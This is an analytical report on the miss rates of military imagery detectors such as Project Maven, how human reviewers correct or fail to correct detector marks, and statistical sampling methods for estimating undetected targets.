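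Manson defines neither "accuracy" nor "detection scores". A detection score could be a test result such as recall, in which case the software was missing 70 to 90 of every 100 targets. It could also be the model's own confidence, in which case a real tank would typically have scored between 0.1 and 0.3, and a threshold of 0.5 would have hidden most tanks from the analysts. Under either reading the software missed a large share of its targets, which fits Manson's statement that it couldn't recognise tanks. Manson's account is the strongest public evidence of such a miss rate in an American detector in operational use.

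The team probably noticed the problem because it knew where some Russian tanks were. It collected more satellite imagery, including pictures of the long column on the road to Kyiv, and had its vendors retrain the algorithms. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the team retrained them overnight and the scores "started to come back up", but doesn't say how far. Bloomberg reported more than fifty rounds of improvement to the Maven Smart System in the first ten months of this work.

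Within a few months the 18th Airborne Corps was regularly passing locations of Russian equipment to Ukraine. Kraus gives 70 locations on some days and a record of 267. These counts show that the retrained system had become useful, but they don't measure what share of the Russian equipment it found. A column of tanks on an open road is also about the easiest thing to spot in a satellite image. A model trained on such images may still have done poorly on a tank under trees, and a test on more images of tanks on open roads would not reveal that.

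In 2023 the US military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels for a possible war over Taiwan. The resulting algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, and officials showed this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be", and that a drop of sea spray can disrupt tracking on a boat with a single camera. There are no percentages for how often the algorithms recognise vessels or how often spray disrupts tracking.

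These failures appeared in the field partly because of policy. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project until 2021, pushed the military to use "minimally tested systems in hot wars", according to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), an excerpt from the book. Cukor argued that only real use would improve the software and teach people when to trust it. The Ukraine episode gives that argument some support, since the algorithms did improve. This policy also meant that the first users worked with a detector whose miss rate in their surroundings was unknown.

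The figures from Bloomberg, The Wire China, Kraus and the Carnegie podcast all rest on Manson's reporting, so they are not four independent confirmations of the same pattern. Kraus observes that readers might wonder whether the project's leaders sometimes gave Manson a curated view. If they did, they would have had little reason to volunteer figures this low, though the project also had angry critics among its own staff. The general pattern has independent support from Shanahan in 2017 and Simpson in 2021, who both said publicly that their software did worse on data that differed from its training data.

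### The Pentagon's test office and mine hunting

The contents pages of the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) list no chapter on Maven among the Army's programmes or those that serve the whole department. DOT&E is the Pentagon office that reports to Congress each year on how weapons perform in realistic tests, so its reports are an obvious place to look for better numbers. The timing may explain the omission, because the report covers a fiscal year that ended in September 2025, about five months before the Pentagon ordered the Maven Smart System to become a programme of record.

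Naval mine hunting resembles imagery search more than most of the weapons in these reports do. Sensors sweep a large area for small objects, and a missed mine can sink a ship. Mine hunting is also easier to test, because a navy can lay dummy mines in known positions and count how many the sensor fails to find. The US Navy's main current system is a package of equipment for the Littoral Combat Ship. DOT&E lists a laser mine detector on a helicopter and a sonar that works with an unmanned boat among the package's components.

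Public reports on this package mostly describe incomplete testing. In the mid-2010s, DOT&E wrote that the Navy had not demonstrated an effective mine-countermeasures capability. The Navy declared the package operational in March 2023 although operational testing was not complete, according to DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*. In May 2023 it did the same for the sonar, according to DOT&E's *AN/AQS-20X*. The Navy conducted no operational test of the ship with the package in fiscal 2024, DOT&E reported the following year.

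By 2025 these ships had replaced four older minesweepers in the Middle East. In March 2026, DOT&E wrote that the Navy still "has not provided sufficient data" from the helicopter's detection and neutralisation systems to determine whether the ship and its package were effective (quoted in Military Times, *The US has counter mine ships homeported in the Middle East*, 2026). Effectiveness here includes destroying mines as well as finding them, and none of these statements gives a detection or miss rate. They show that a system can replace its predecessor while the official testers still lack the data to judge it, even in a field where misses are comparatively simple to count.

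### What the NGA reports instead

The NGA publicly discusses how much its models do and how quickly. At a meeting with reporters in August 2024, Whitworth, then the agency's director, said that the number of models was significant but declined to give it. He said that daily detections were rising steeply and that Americans would be happy to hear how steeply, but "I don't think we need to show those metrics". The Defense Writers Group transcript contains no figure for false alarms or misses either, although Whitworth also announced a pilot scheme for accrediting models at the meeting.

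Whitworth gave one figure, in answer to a question about Gaza. He said that a product that once took about 600 staff hours now took about 200, thanks to computer vision and better archiving. He didn't say how much of the saving came from each, or whether anyone had checked if the faster product left out things that the slower one included.

Mark Munsell, the NGA's director of data and digital innovation, told Bloomberg that Maven's biggest advantage was scale. He said the aim was to use algorithms in place of a person who has to open an image, scan it, find everything on it and report to a commander. By his account, the detector is meant to take over the search itself, which makes recall the most important number to know about it. The NGA has not published that number.

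An NGA official, whom Manson doesn't name in the excerpt, said that computer vision took the United States from being able to hit fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that adding large language models to the platform raised that to 5,000. GZERO Media (2026) gives the 1,000 and 5,000 figures as targets that the system could "process", which is a different measure because a system can process targets that nobody attacks. Spread evenly over 24 hours, 5,000 targets a day is about one every 17 seconds. Many teams would share that work, but the pace helps to explain why the officer in Kraus's review described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

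*The Brain of the Battlefield*, an article by the US military's media service (DVIDS) about an Army V Corps exercise, says that Maven flags objects in thousands of hours of video, "bypassing hours of tedious monitoring and scanning".

A rising number of detections doesn't show that recall has improved, since detections also increase when more satellites send more images. Time saved doesn't show it either, because a search also takes less time when analysts skip part of the imagery.

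The NGA has a reasonable case for keeping its recall by terrain and vehicle type secret, because an enemy could use those figures to put vehicles where they are most likely to be missed. The case for withholding a general statement that the agency measures misses, and how, is much weaker. Without that statement, outsiders can't tell whether the miss rate is classified or has never been measured. Journalists have few other ways to find out, since, as Kraus notes, Project Maven's budget is classified and the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years.

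### Civilian deaths in Somalia and Syria

On 18 November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, published an investigation that found no evidence for the claim by some of Maven's supporters that it makes targeting more precise and saves civilian lives. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Maven arrived there according to Manson's book.

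According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the investigation, Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes that killed at least 25 civilians in the two years before Maven, and 153 that killed at least 79 in the two years after. About one strike in seven was accompanied by reports of civilians killed or injured before Maven, compared with more than one in five afterwards.

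Much of the increase in deaths reflects more strikes. At the earlier rate of about 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths are therefore attributable to the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 to a higher toll per strike. Maven could have contributed to both by producing more targets or worse ones. So could President Trump's decision, shortly before Maven arrived, to designate part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes there.

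The investigation acknowledges that other factors played a part and that it is "nigh impossible" to establish the role of AI in enough cases to draw significant conclusions, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. *Maven's dawn*, the version of the article that Airwars published, reports that the number of strikes Maven assisted in Iraq and Syria remains classified. The counts give reason to doubt that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, but they can't show that it increased harm, and they don't measure its miss rate. A detector could contribute to a civilian's death by marking a farm tool as a weapon (a false alarm) or by failing to mark a family standing near the target (a miss). A death toll doesn't distinguish these errors from each other or from a commander's decision that involved no software.

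The investigation gives more detail about a case in Syria. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim, and the Pentagon has not released the results of a second review.

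If the detector's job was to find vehicles, this detection was correct and made up for a human miss. The same box was a false alarm if the job was to find only enemy vehicles and the survivor's account is right. A test would need to define what the detector should find before anyone could count misses or false alarms. In this case, finding the vehicle was easier than identifying who was in it, and the fatal outcome depended on that identification.

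### The strike on the school in Minab

The school strike in Minab needs equally careful reading on the question of misses. It killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, and the deaths quickly became part of the argument about military AI. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, for example, Livingstone (2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

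Press accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

None of this shows that a detector missed an object. Showing that would require an image of the site containing an object the detector was supposed to find, and a record that the detector didn't flag it. If a target list described the building wrongly because the information was old, a detector with perfect recall for vehicles and launchers would not have corrected the list. The charge of over-reliance on AI is broader and could turn out to include a computer vision failure, but no public account has shown one.

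### The figures side by side

| Year | What the figure describes | Figure | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Maven on ScanEagle video, Middle East | About 60%, then about 80% | Correct labelling |
| From late 2017 | Maven on drone video, Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Precision below 50% |
| 2021 | Experimental Air Force program, new sensor and angle | Right about 25% of the time, confident 90% | Precision or correct labelling |
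| 2024 | Maven identifying a tank | About 60%, as low as 30% in snow or cloud | Possibly recall |
| 2024 | Analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps identifying a tank | About 84% | Possibly recall |
| Reported 2026 | Maven in the Philippines | 30% or lower | Unstated |
| 2022, reported 2026 | Maven in Ukraine before retraining | 10 to 30% | Recall, another test score or the model's own confidence |

None of these sources gives recall for a fielded American imagery detector, meaning the share of known targets it found in a described set of images. Bloomberg's 60 percent figure comes closest. It suggests that Maven may have been missing a substantial share of tanks in early 2024, perhaps four in ten, but it doesn't establish that rate and is too old to describe the models in use now. A detection rate for a mine-hunting sensor wouldn't be a good substitute, because finding mines in the sea is a very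 different task from finding trucks under trees.

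## Experiments on how well human reviewers correct a detector

People can correct a detector by rejecting its false alarms and, if they can see the whole image, by finding targets it didn't mark. Experiments suggest that reviewers reject most false alarms but also some real targets. They also find many unmarked targets, though often fewer than they would have found if the image had no marks.

Much of this evidence comes from breast screening, where radiologists have spent about two decades using software that marks suspicious areas. None of the experiments below used satellite images, and many of the volunteers had no professional training. The percentages are therefore better evidence of how reviewers make mistakes than of how often imagery analysts would make them.

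### Rejecting false alarms

A face-recognition algorithm scores how alike two photographs are and declares a match above a threshold, much as a detector flags an object. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when such a match is wrong. For each of four commercial algorithms, they selected pairs of different people that the algorithm would wrongly match, at three levels of strictness. Then 801 untrained volunteers each judged 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine of different people and three of the same person, without knowing what the algorithm had decided.

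Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5 percent of the false matches at the loosest setting and 21 percent at the strictest. A strict threshold cuts the number of false matches about a hundredfold, and the ones that remain are the most convincing. Reviewers therefore accept a larger share of them but far fewer in total.

The four algorithms were about equally accurate on the usual measures, but reviewers did much better with some than with others. Judging by the study's figures, at the strictest setting reviewers accepted about 17 percent of the false matches from two of the algorithms and 29 percent from the worst. Two detectors with the same precision could likewise leave quite different numbers of false alarms after review, so an agency choosing between them should test each one with its own analysts.

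Reviewers also accepted only 67 percent of the true matches. If analysts behaved this way with the detector that flags 80 of 100 vehicles and raises 20 false alarms, they would remove about 16 of the false alarms but also about 26 of the real vehicles, which they would log as false alarms. Review would raise precision from 80 to 93 percent but lower recall from 80 to 54 percent.

That probably understates how well trained analysts would do. Edakoth and colleagues chose the hardest pairs and counted "I am not sure" as a rejection. They also acknowledge that showing three times as many false pairs as true ones may have made people more likely to reject.

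However, professionals do reject correct marks. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a breast screening study, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms that the original screeners had passed as clear. Thirty-one of the women turned out to have cancer before their next screening. The software marked the site of the cancer in 52 percent of those cases, but radiologists who could see the marks identified cancer in only 42 percent of their readings of those cases. They must have dismissed nearly one in five of the correctly marked cancers, and possibly more.

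The general pattern should carry over to overhead imagery, though the 80 percent figure probably won't. People have brain regions specialised for faces, and the photographs were sharp and evenly lit, whereas a truck in a satellite image may be a small smudge. An analyst who opens a flagged detection also knows the software has labelled it a target. Edakoth and colleagues deliberately withheld that information and warn that supplying it could make reviewers less likely to notice false matches.

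### Finding targets that have no mark

Researchers working for the US Army studied the problem of unmarked targets in the 1990s. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) used helmet-mounted displays that pointed the wearer to half of the targets, and they included a high-priority target that the wearer wasn't expecting. Yeh (2000) later studied similar displays in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* and found that cues helped people detect the targets they expected but drew attention away from unexpected ones. People were more likely to notice an unexpected target near a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable.

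A detector marks only the kinds of object its developers trained it to find, so it would leave a new type of missile launcher unmarked beside a row of marked trucks, much like Yeh's unexpected target. If analysts respond to reliability as Yeh's volunteers did, they may be less likely to notice the launcher as the detector gets better at finding trucks.

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, measured the effect on ordinary unmarked targets. They pasted images of a cancer onto normal mammograms and taught 24 people with no medical training to find it. In the main test, each volunteer judged 5,000 images, 100 of which contained the cancer. Of those 100, 60 had a red box around the cancer, 20 had a box in the wrong place, and 20 had no box. About a quarter of the cancer-free images also had a box. In an earlier experiment, a separate group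 of 24 had searched similar images without boxes. The table gives the share of cancers that volunteers missed.

| | Cancer in 2% of images | Cancer in 50% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the cancer | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Box in the wrong place | 14.8% | 2.5% |
| No box on this image | 25.8% | 1.7% |
| Separate group, no boxes on any image | 10.2% | 0.7% |

When cancers were rare, volunteers used to seeing boxes missed unmarked cancers about two and a half times as often as people who had never had boxes. Across all 100 cancers, the volunteers with boxes missed 11.5 percent, slightly more than the group without them. The boxes shifted misses from marked to unmarked cancers without reducing the total. The comparison is imperfect because the groups were different people and the group with boxes judged five times as many rare-cancer images, so fatigue or boredom may explain part of the gap.

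The figure for misplaced boxes probably overstates how well the volunteers did. They answered only "present" or "absent" and didn't point to the cancer, so a volunteer who answered "present" because of a misplaced box got credit for finding a cancer that was somewhere else. This may be why volunteers seemed to miss fewer cancers with a misplaced box than with no box. An imagery test should have analysts click on each object they find.

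Other experiments have also found that marks can harm the search for unmarked targets. In a 2012 eye-tracking study, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe found that people missed unmarked targets more often than marked ones. Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, used an artificial task modelled on breast screening and found that the harm grew when targets became rarer. Professionals can be affected too. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, cite a study in which eight radiologists detected fewer abnormalities in areas that the software hadn't marked.

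### Attention and early stopping

Marks could cause people to overlook other targets by drawing their attention. A bright box is hard to ignore, and looking at it leaves less time for the rest of the image. Kunar and Watson told some volunteers in capital letters to ignore the boxes, but the boxes still affected their answers.

Analysts may also stop searching sooner because they feel finished once they have checked every box, or when they open an image with no boxes. Response times in the 2017 experiments fit this explanation. On cancer-free images without a box, volunteers who were used to boxes answered after an average of 0.67 seconds, compared with 0.93 seconds for the group that never had them. Practice could explain some of that difference, since the faster group saw many more images.

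Reviewers don't always seem to stop searching early. *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (AuntMinnieEurope, 2015) reported on an eye-tracking study of people searching colon scans for polyps. Detection software drew their attention to polyps sooner, but they spent longer on the scans than without it. They may have spent the extra time checking the software's marks, which would have done little to help them find unmarked polyps. Total viewing time is therefore weak evidence that an analyst searched the whole image.

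If attention is the main problem, hiding the detector's marks until the analyst has finished searching should help. US regulators require this order for mammograms. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested it with 20 volunteers and a cancer in 10 percent of the images. Volunteers missed 29 percent of the cancers when the marks were visible from the start and 21 percent when they searched first, with no increase in false alarms.

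This is less encouraging for imagery than it sounds, because the improvement came from images with a box in the wrong place. Searching first made no reliable difference on images that had a cancer but no box. Volunteers spent only about half a second on their second look, so they can hardly have searched the image again. Kunar thinks it more likely that they trusted the software to have spotted something they had missed. As in 2017, they didn't have to point to the cancer, so some of the improvement may come from volunteers believing a wrong box and still being marked correct. Searching first also made volunteers miss more of the correctly marked cancers, 11 percent instead of 6 percent.

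People may also search less carefully when they know that marks will follow. Kunar cites eye-tracking work by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers looked at less of the image on their first pass than when no software was involved. An agency that adopts this order should record how much of the image analysts view before the marks appear.

Letting people decide when to see the marks has given mixed results. Drew and colleagues found that showing marks on request did not make people worse at detecting unmarked targets. In Kunar's version, volunteers asked for the marks on only 34 percent of images and missed 32 percent of the cancers, compared with 26 percent when the marks appeared automatically, but they raised far fewer false alarms. Kunar suggests that Drew's volunteers may have used the marks more because they earned points for good results.

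### Rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without software. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that Kunar describes, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one image in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. Searchers who rarely find anything give up on each image sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target.

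Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of an urban hospital over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare in the radiologists' daily practice. The radiologists missed about 30 percent of the added cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed a much smaller share.

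Kunar's table separates the effect of rarity from the effect of the boxes. Among people who never saw boxes, making the cancer rare raised the miss rate from 0.7 to 10.2 percent. Among people who had come to expect boxes, the miss rate for rare cancers without a box was 25.8 percent.

Vehicles are rare in most overhead imagery, so an analyst's score on a test set full of vehicles will overstate how well the same analyst finds them in open desert. Rarity probably affects accept-or-reject review as well. Analysts may become reluctant to accept real detections when most of those flagged are false alarms, and may accept false alarms too readily when nearly all are real. A test of reviewers should therefore contain roughly the mix of real and false detections that they see at work.

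### When marks and warnings help

Marks can still improve detection overall. In the study of 19 radiologists, cancer detection rose from 32 percent of readings without the software to 42 percent with it, and 17 of the radiologists improved. All 19 also recalled more healthy women for further tests, with the overall rate rising from 17 to 24 percent of readings. Some of the extra detections may therefore have come from a greater readiness to recall anyone. Cancer was also present in about a quarter of the cases, far more often than in ordinary screening, which may have made the marks look less harmful than they would be in routine work.

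Kunar and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a harder version of their task, where volunteers had to look for several kinds of mass. Without the software, volunteers missed 20 percent of the cancers when targets were rare. With it, a different group missed 3 percent of the cancers inside a box and 16 percent of those on images with no box. The software did not appear to make volunteers miss more cancers that had no box, except when it drew a box elsewhere on the image by mistake, and then they missed 24 percent. But false alarms rose from 13 percent of images without a mass to 32 percent when the software drew no box and 47 percent when it drew one. Imagery analysts who reported vehicles that often would soon overwhelm whoever had to check their reports.

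Telling people about the software's mistakes takes little effort and helps a little. Kunar and Watson ran three experiments with 40 volunteers each, comparing warnings about the boxes with praise for them. A mild warning that the boxes could cause people to miss a cancer made no difference. A blunt warning said that the boxes were often wrong and told volunteers to ignore them. It reduced misses on images with a misplaced box when half of all images contained a cancer, but when only 10 percent did, it reduced false alarms and not misses. No warning in any of the three experiments reliably helped people find a cancer on an image without a box, which is the case most like a lone vehicle in a stretch of unflagged desert.

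An agency should still warn its analysts that the detector misses objects, if only to keep them from treating unmarked ground as empty. But it shouldn't count the warning as a safeguard against misses, especially where targets are rare.

### What marked whole images could recover

An agency may switch from having analysts accept or reject each detection to showing them whole images with the detections marked. The share of the detector's missed objects that analysts then find is roughly the share located in the areas they search, multiplied by the chance that they notice an unmarked object there.

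If the detector misses 20 of 100 vehicles, analysts who searched all the ground would find about 15 of them, assuming they noticed 74 percent of the unmarked vehicles, as Kunar's volunteers did with rare cancers. Recall after review would rise from 80 to 95 percent if the analysts also accepted every correct detection. This estimate is far too hopeful for a wide-area search. Kunar's volunteers viewed one mammogram at a time, and the researchers had made sure that the cancers were clearly visible to anyone who looked straight at them. BAE's analysts, who searched a whole satellite image without marks, each found only about half of the known aircraft.

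At that rate, analysts who searched everything would find 10 of the 20 missed vehicles but would lose most of the time the detector had saved. If the missed vehicles were spread evenly over the ground and analysts had time to search only a quarter of it, they would find two or three, raising recall to about 82 or 83 percent. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has published the corresponding numbers for imagery analysts working with a detector's marks.

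Even these estimates may be too high, because they rest on the assumption that the vehicles a detector misses are no harder to see than the rest. In Kunar's experiments, the researchers chose which cancers had no box, whereas real software tends to miss the faint ones. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the software marked 10 of the 11 cancers that the original screeners should have caught, but only 5 of the 20 that showed minimal signs. Similarly, both the detector and the analyst may miss a vehicle under netting because it is hard to see.

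The change makes most sense for a small area, such as a single airfield, where an analyst has time to look at all the ground. Over a whole province, analysts may do little more than accept or reject what the detector flags, unless the agency assigns them to search for missed objects and allows time for it.

Each unmarked vehicle that an analyst finds would also give the detector a training example that accept-or-reject review can't supply. But like complaints from the field, these finds give only a minimum count of the detector's misses, even if a second reader searches without seeing its marks.

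## Estimating misses by sampling imagery that was not flagged

An agency can estimate how many targets its detector misses by drawing unflagged tiles at random and having people search them. The share of those tiles that contain a target is the elusion rate. A random sample represents all the unflagged imagery, including ground that nobody had reason to look at.

A sample of a few thousand unflagged tiles may be enough to estimate misses when targets are common, but rare targets can require hundreds of thousands.

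### Running the check

1. Fix what the check covers. Before drawing any tiles, the agency writes down the target class, region, period, model version and confidence threshold. An example would be trucks longer than six metres, in one province, in March, with version 4 of the model at a threshold of 0.5. If developers replace the model in mid-March, the result describes a mixture of two detectors.

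2. Choose the tile and list every tile. A tile should be small enough for a person to search thoroughly at full resolution. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *IS-COUNT*, a study of counting objects in satellite images, had online workers count buildings in tiles 192 metres on a side. The workers' counts came out slightly low, possibly because they left out buildings on the edges. Showing searchers a margin around each tile, and assigning each vehicle to the tile that contains its centre, should avoid this. The list must also include ground that an early filter discarded as empty, since targets lost there are misses too.

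3. Draw unflagged tiles at random. Software should make the draw, and the agency should keep the list and the random seed so that an outsider can repeat it. If a tile turns out to be cloudy, it stays in the sample and the searcher records the cloud. It is tempting to open 30 whole images of 100 tiles each instead of 3,000 scattered tiles. But missed vehicles often stand together, so 30 images usually carry much less information, and the intervals below would be too narrow.

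4. Have people search every sampled tile completely. They should not know what the detector did with each tile, so the agency mixes in some flagged ones. Searchers also overlook things, which the next section deals with. The calculations here assume that they don't.

5. Convert the elusion rate into recall, and report a confidence interval with it.

Meng and colleagues' workers took 43 minutes on average to label about 100 tiles. At that pace, 3,000 tiles would take about 22 hours and BAE's whole image about 170 hours. BAE's analysts spent 2 to 11 hours on the image, so a tile-by-tile search is far slower than an ordinary one. Looking for a truck under trees could well take longer than counting buildings.

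### From the elusion rate to recall

Suppose software cuts a month of imagery into 1,000,000 tiles, each with at most one target. The detector flags 10,000 tiles, and analysts confirm a target in 8,000 of them. People then search 3,000 of the 990,000 unflagged tiles and find a target in three.

The elusion rate is 3 out of 3,000, or 0.1 percent. At that rate, 990,000 tiles would contain about 990 misses. Estimated recall is therefore 8,000 ÷ (8,000 + 990), or 89 percent.

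The sample contained only three misses, and another random draw could easily have produced one or six. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in at least 95 percent of repeated draws. For 3 out of 3,000, the exact binomial interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.29 percent, which corresponds to roughly 200 to 2,900 total misses and recall between 73 and 98 percent. Reporting only the 89 percent estimate would omit the possibility that the detector is missing a quarter of the targets.

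Finding no targets in the sample doesn't show that there were no misses. If the true elusion rate is e, the chance of finding nothing in n tiles is (1 − e)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when n × e is about 3. The highest elusion rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample is therefore about 3 ÷ n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. For 3,000 tiles it is 0.1 percent, which again allows about 990 misses. The agency can say with 95 percent confidence that recall is at least 89 percent. (This is a one-sided limit. The upper end of a two-sided 95 percent interval would be about 3.7 ÷ n.)

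An agency that wants to show recall of at least 90 percent has to rule out more than 889 misses. A sample of about 3,300 tiles would do it if none contained a target, but a detector with 95 percent recall would usually fail that test. It would have about 420 misses, and the searchers would find at least one about three times in four. To give such a detector an 80 percent chance of passing, the agency would need about 19,000 tiles and could allow up to 10 of them to contain a target. It should set both numbers before drawing the sample, because the confidence level no longer holds if it keeps adding tiles until the result looks good.

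### When targets are rare

Now suppose the same detector searches an equally large area with far fewer targets. It still raises 2,000 false alarms, but analysts confirm only 80 tiles.

| Confirmed tiles | Targets found in 3,000 unflagged tiles | Implied misses | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 3 | About 990 | 89% (range 73–98%) |
| 8,000 | 0 | Up to about 990 | At least 89% |
| 80 | 3 | About 1,000 | 7% (range 3–28%) |
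| 80 | 0 | Up to about 1,000 | At least 7% |

If a sample of 3,000 tiles contains no missed targets, the upper limit on the elusion rate is 0.1 percent in both areas. That result is reassuring in the first area but nearly worthless in the second, so judging a detector by its elusion rate also requires knowing how many targets it found.

With 80 confirmed tiles, nine misses would bring recall below 90 percent. To be 95 percent confident that there are fewer than nine, the agency would have to search roughly 280,000 unflagged tiles and find no misses. The rule of three gives about 330,000, which is too high because it ignores that the sample is a large share of the imagery. Searching 280,000 tiles at the pace of Meng and colleagues' workers would take about 2,000 hours, or a year of one person's work.

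*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2019) notes that when events are rare, a uniform random sample is unlikely to contain enough positive cases to support a conclusion. It recommends sampling more often where positive cases are likely.

### Looking harder where misses are likely

If the system keeps the scores of discarded candidates, the agency can use them to sort unflagged tiles into groups, called strata, and sample some more heavily. It then estimates the misses in each stratum and adds them up. The scores don't have to be calibrated, because people still search tiles in every stratum. Bad scores make the estimate less precise, but they don't make it systematically too high or too low.

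The first area has 990 misses. If 20,000 of its unflagged tiles contain a candidate just below the threshold, and 790 of the misses are among them, the other 970,000 tiles hold the remaining 200. A simple random sample of 3,000 unflagged tiles would estimate the number of misses with a standard error of about 570. Taking about 650 tiles from the small stratum and 2,350 from the large one would reduce the standard error to about 325. A simple random sample would need over 9,000 tiles to do as well.

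The gain depends on how many misses have a candidate just below the threshold. If only 200 did and 790 had none, the best split of 3,000 tiles would reduce the standard error only to about 540. The earlier experiments with *ContextShift* and standard detectors suggest that a large share of misses can lack a usable candidate, so an agency shouldn't count on the first result.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested stratified sampling in a simulation of software that classifies text by topic. True recall was 0.95, and taking 60 items from each of ten score bands cut the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. The simulation assumed error rates for each band, and an agency with a new detector wouldn't know those rates.

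Importance sampling gives each tile its own chance of being selected. The agency then weights each target found by the inverse of its tile's chance, so a target in a tile with ten times the average chance counts a tenth as much as one in a tile with the average chance.

Meng and colleagues' method, IS-Count, uses maps of population or night-time light to set each image's chance of being sampled. The maps are free, so researchers need to buy only the images they sample. Meng and colleagues estimated the number of buildings in the United States from 0.01 percent of the imagery. The average error was 7.5 percent with uniform sampling and 1.1 percent when they sampled in proportion to night-time light. For brick kilns in Bangladesh, with 2 percent of the imagery, the error was slightly higher with night-time light (11.5 percent) than with uniform sampling (9.8 percent). Fitting the map to a small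 number of labelled images improved the kiln estimates.

An agency looking for missed vehicles might instead give locations closer to roads or known bases a higher chance of selection. This would work well for vehicles parked in those expected places. A vehicle hidden deep in a forest would have a tiny chance of selection, so most samples would include no such vehicles, and a sample that included one would produce a huge estimate.

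### DISCount and its two tests

Perez, Maji and Sheldon (2023), in *DISCOUNT*, use the detector itself to decide where people look. Their method, DISCount, draws tiles in proportion to the detector's own counts and then corrects the total:

estimated total = G × average of (f ÷ g)

G is the detector's count over all tiles, g is its count in a sampled tile, and f is the true count a person finds there. Suppose the detector counts 10,000 damaged buildings in total. People check three tiles where it counted 4, 2 and 5, and find 5, 2 and 3. The ratios f/g are 1.25, 1 and 0.6, which average 0.95, so the estimate is 0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500.

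The estimate is unbiased only if g is above zero wherever a target exists. Without this condition, tiles where the detector counted nothing could never be selected, and those tiles contain the misses. Perez and colleagues suggest adding a small amount to every count, which satisfies the condition but doesn't make the method a good way to find misses.

In the example with 8,000 confirmed tiles, if g is 1 for each flagged tile and 0.001 for each unflagged one, only about 270 of 3,000 draws would land on unflagged tiles. With 990 misses spread over 990,000 tiles, about three samples in four would include no misses and give an estimate of zero. A sample with one miss would give an estimate of about 3,700. Because an agency draws only one sample, its estimate could be far off even though the average over many samples would be correct.

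DISCount was also built to estimate a total, and a modest error in that total can exceed the number of misses. If the true total is 8,990, an estimate 20 percent too high makes recall appear to be 74 percent, and one 20 percent too low makes it appear to be 111 percent. Analysts have already reviewed the flagged tiles, so the agency would do better to apply the method only to the unflagged ones, using the scores of discarded candidates in place of g.

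Perez and colleagues tried DISCount on 113 satellite images of the area around Palu, Indonesia, which a tsunami struck in 2018. The detector's uncorrected count of damaged buildings was off by about 136 percent. DISCount reduced the error to 20 percent with about a third as many tiles as uniform sampling needed. The true counts came from a labelled public dataset, so they could include buildings that the detector had missed.

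The paper's abstract reports a larger labour saving, a factor of 9 to 12. That figure assumes that people only verify the detector's boxes, at 9 seconds each, instead of drawing and verifying their own, at 34.5 seconds. This accept-or-reject review won't find buildings the detector missed, so the relevant saving for measuring misses is the factor of three.

The second test used weather radar, which picks up flocks of swallows and martins as they leave their roosts at dawn. The counts it treated as true came from *Long-term analysis of persistence and size of swallow and martin roosts* by Belotti, Deng and colleagues (2023). They ran a detector over radar scans from 12 stations and kept up to 100 candidates per scan with scores of at least 0.05. Three people then screened those candidates, but the article describes no search for roosts elsewhere in the scans.

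A roost that the detector missed is therefore also missing from the ground truth. Belotti and colleagues chose the low threshold to capture every roost, and it may have captured nearly all of them, but their data can't confirm that. The condition on g also can't fail in this test, because the data contain birds only where the detector reported some. The roost results show that DISCount can correct for false alarms and miscounted birds, but not that it can measure misses.

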